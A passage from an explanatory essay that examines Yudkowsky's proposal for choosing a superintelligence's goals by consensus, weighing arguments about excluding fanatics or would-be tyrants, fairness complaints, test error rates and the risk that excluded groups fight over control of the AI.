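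5. The contributors' extrapolation votes on the new result, and the AI carries it out if the vote is yes.
6. If the vote is no again, the AI shuts down safely. People then rethink the project or follow a course they agreed on beforehand.

In each vote, the AI also removes any thought the contributors have that a later step might suit them better. Yudkowsky wants them to reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow.

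Because step 4 can drop only part of a person, it doesn't necessarily exclude the 90%. Suppose that out of 100 people, 90 are each four-fifths selfish and one-fifth caring, while the other 10 are entirely caring. If the AI keeps only the caring parts and weights them by size, the 90 have a total weight of 18 and the 10 have a weight of 10. The majority still has most of the influence, but only through its caring parts.

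Leaving out people who are indifferent to others also fails to exclude some dangerous people. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls isn't indifferent to them. Bob may care a great deal about everyone's welfare and still think that the AI must punish Dave.

### Whether the excluded can complain

Yudkowsky thinks that those who lose influence in step 4 have no coherent complaint, because if acting unilaterally is acceptable, then the contributors may unilaterally drop the parts of people that would do so. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the AI include the part of her that would seize power if it could. The contributors can answer that they tried including it, that the result was terrible, and that she has no "coherent interpersonal grounds" for rebuking them.

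This is a good answer to someone who appeals to a rule of fairness that he would break himself. But Bob could believe that God has authorised only the faithful to rule. He can then claim power for himself and deny it to the contributors without contradiction. He can't give them a reason that they would accept as equals, and perhaps "interpersonal" is meant to cover only such reasons. If so, Yudkowsky's test is close to Rawls's, and it rests on a moral view that Bob rejects.

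Alice has a better complaint. She might think seizing power is always wrong, admit that power would corrupt her, and point out that she has never had any. Courts punish people for what they have done, but her treatment under step 4 depends on what she would do in a situation she will probably never face. Yudkowsky could reply that the procedure isn't a punishment, and that nobody has a right to help steer a superintelligence. That reply is more convincing if the AI still protects Alice.

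Someone who remains in the agreement can also object on Alice's behalf. The AI keeps Alice's daughter in the agreement if she cares about other people, and she may want it to listen to her mother.

The exclusion wouldn't be right just because nobody could coherently complain about it. A thief is in no position to complain when somebody steals from him, but most people would say stealing from him is still wrong. The contributors need their own reason for excluding Alice, and in Yudkowsky's example that reason is to protect the artificial people.

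He defends the shutdown in step 6 on the different grounds that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. This seems to justify switching the AI off, but it doesn't justify replacing it with one that serves only the contributors, which some of them might propose when they rethink the project.

### Where to stop

Designers who want an agreement might exclude as few people as they can, dropping only those who refuse unconditionally or demand too much. Cederborg's warning about people who can only just be persuaded applies to this policy. Suppose a world without AI is worth 0 to each heretic and the best possible future is worth 100. Three fanatics, Kurt, Lena and Max, will accept the AI only if it makes life worse for heretics. Kurt demands that it take 20 from each heretic, Lena 95 and Max 150. A restriction that satisfies one of them also satisfies anyone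 who demands less.

| Whom the scheme excludes | Most that each heretic can get |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No agreement is possible |
| Max | 5 |
| Max and Lena | 80 |
| Max, Lena and Kurt | 100 |

With Max in the group, the heretics would have to accept −50, so they refuse. Dropping him makes an agreement possible, but on Lena's terms. The heretics get almost nothing, but they accept because it is slightly better than a world without AI.

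This objection is less serious for a scheme that chooses its members by their willingness to offer fair terms. Rawls's test would exclude Kurt along with Lena and Max, since a heretic couldn't accept even Kurt's demand as an equal. But it excludes many more people than a deal requires, and each additional exclusion needs a defence.

### Labels, retaliation and numbers

A rule that excludes fanatics gives everybody a motive to call their rivals fanatics. The question in step 4, what a person would do with unchecked power, is especially open to abuse because nobody can observe the answer. A government could claim that its enemies would all be tyrants, and they would have trouble proving otherwise.

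Honest mistakes could exclude many people too. Suppose one person in 1,000 would be a tyrant, and a test classifies 99% of people correctly, tyrants and others alike. Among 8 billion people, it would catch about 7.9 million tyrants and wrongly exclude about 80 million others. Only 9% of the people it excluded would be tyrants. A superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes, but humans might be unable to check whether it did.

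Exclusion may also start the fight that a consensus scheme is supposed to prevent. The reader's comment on Arbital's page argues that if the goal is cooperation, the natural approach is to give each individual enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Even equal votes would sharply reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. By this reasoning, the weaker people are, the safer it is to leave them out, whatever they want.

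Protecting the people left out of an agreement can reduce the danger that they attack. Suppose an excluded state has a 15% chance of seizing the AI, which would be worth 100 to it, and would lose 10 by trying. Attacking is then worth 15 − 10 = 5. The state does better by keeping the peace if the AI would give its citizens a future worth 20 anyway, but does better by attacking if the AI would give them nothing. This won't deter someone like Bob, who cares more about punishing heretics than about his own comfort, but there may not be enough people like him to start a war.

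One of Cederborg's critics agrees that excluding people generally makes it harder to settle on a goal for AI, and that a war over the goal could be catastrophic. But he thinks fanatics are unpopular enough to leave out safely. He also guesses that after reflection nobody would still want anyone tortured forever, in which case the exclusion would have no downside.

The number of people excluded depends on where designers draw the line. If they excluded only people who would create Hell, and one person in a million would, that would be 8,000 people. If they excluded everyone who would destroy a stranger's money when deciding alone, and the 4% who did so in the largest experiment were typical of the world, that would be 320 million. Unpopularity is also a poor guide to who deserves exclusion, since heretics have often been unpopular and their neighbours could leave them out fairly safely.

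The critic's argument doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's selfish majority, who make up 90% of humanity and would have the numbers to fight back. The contributors' best hope of avoiding a war would be to give these people nearly everything they wanted except the power to own and hurt artificial people.
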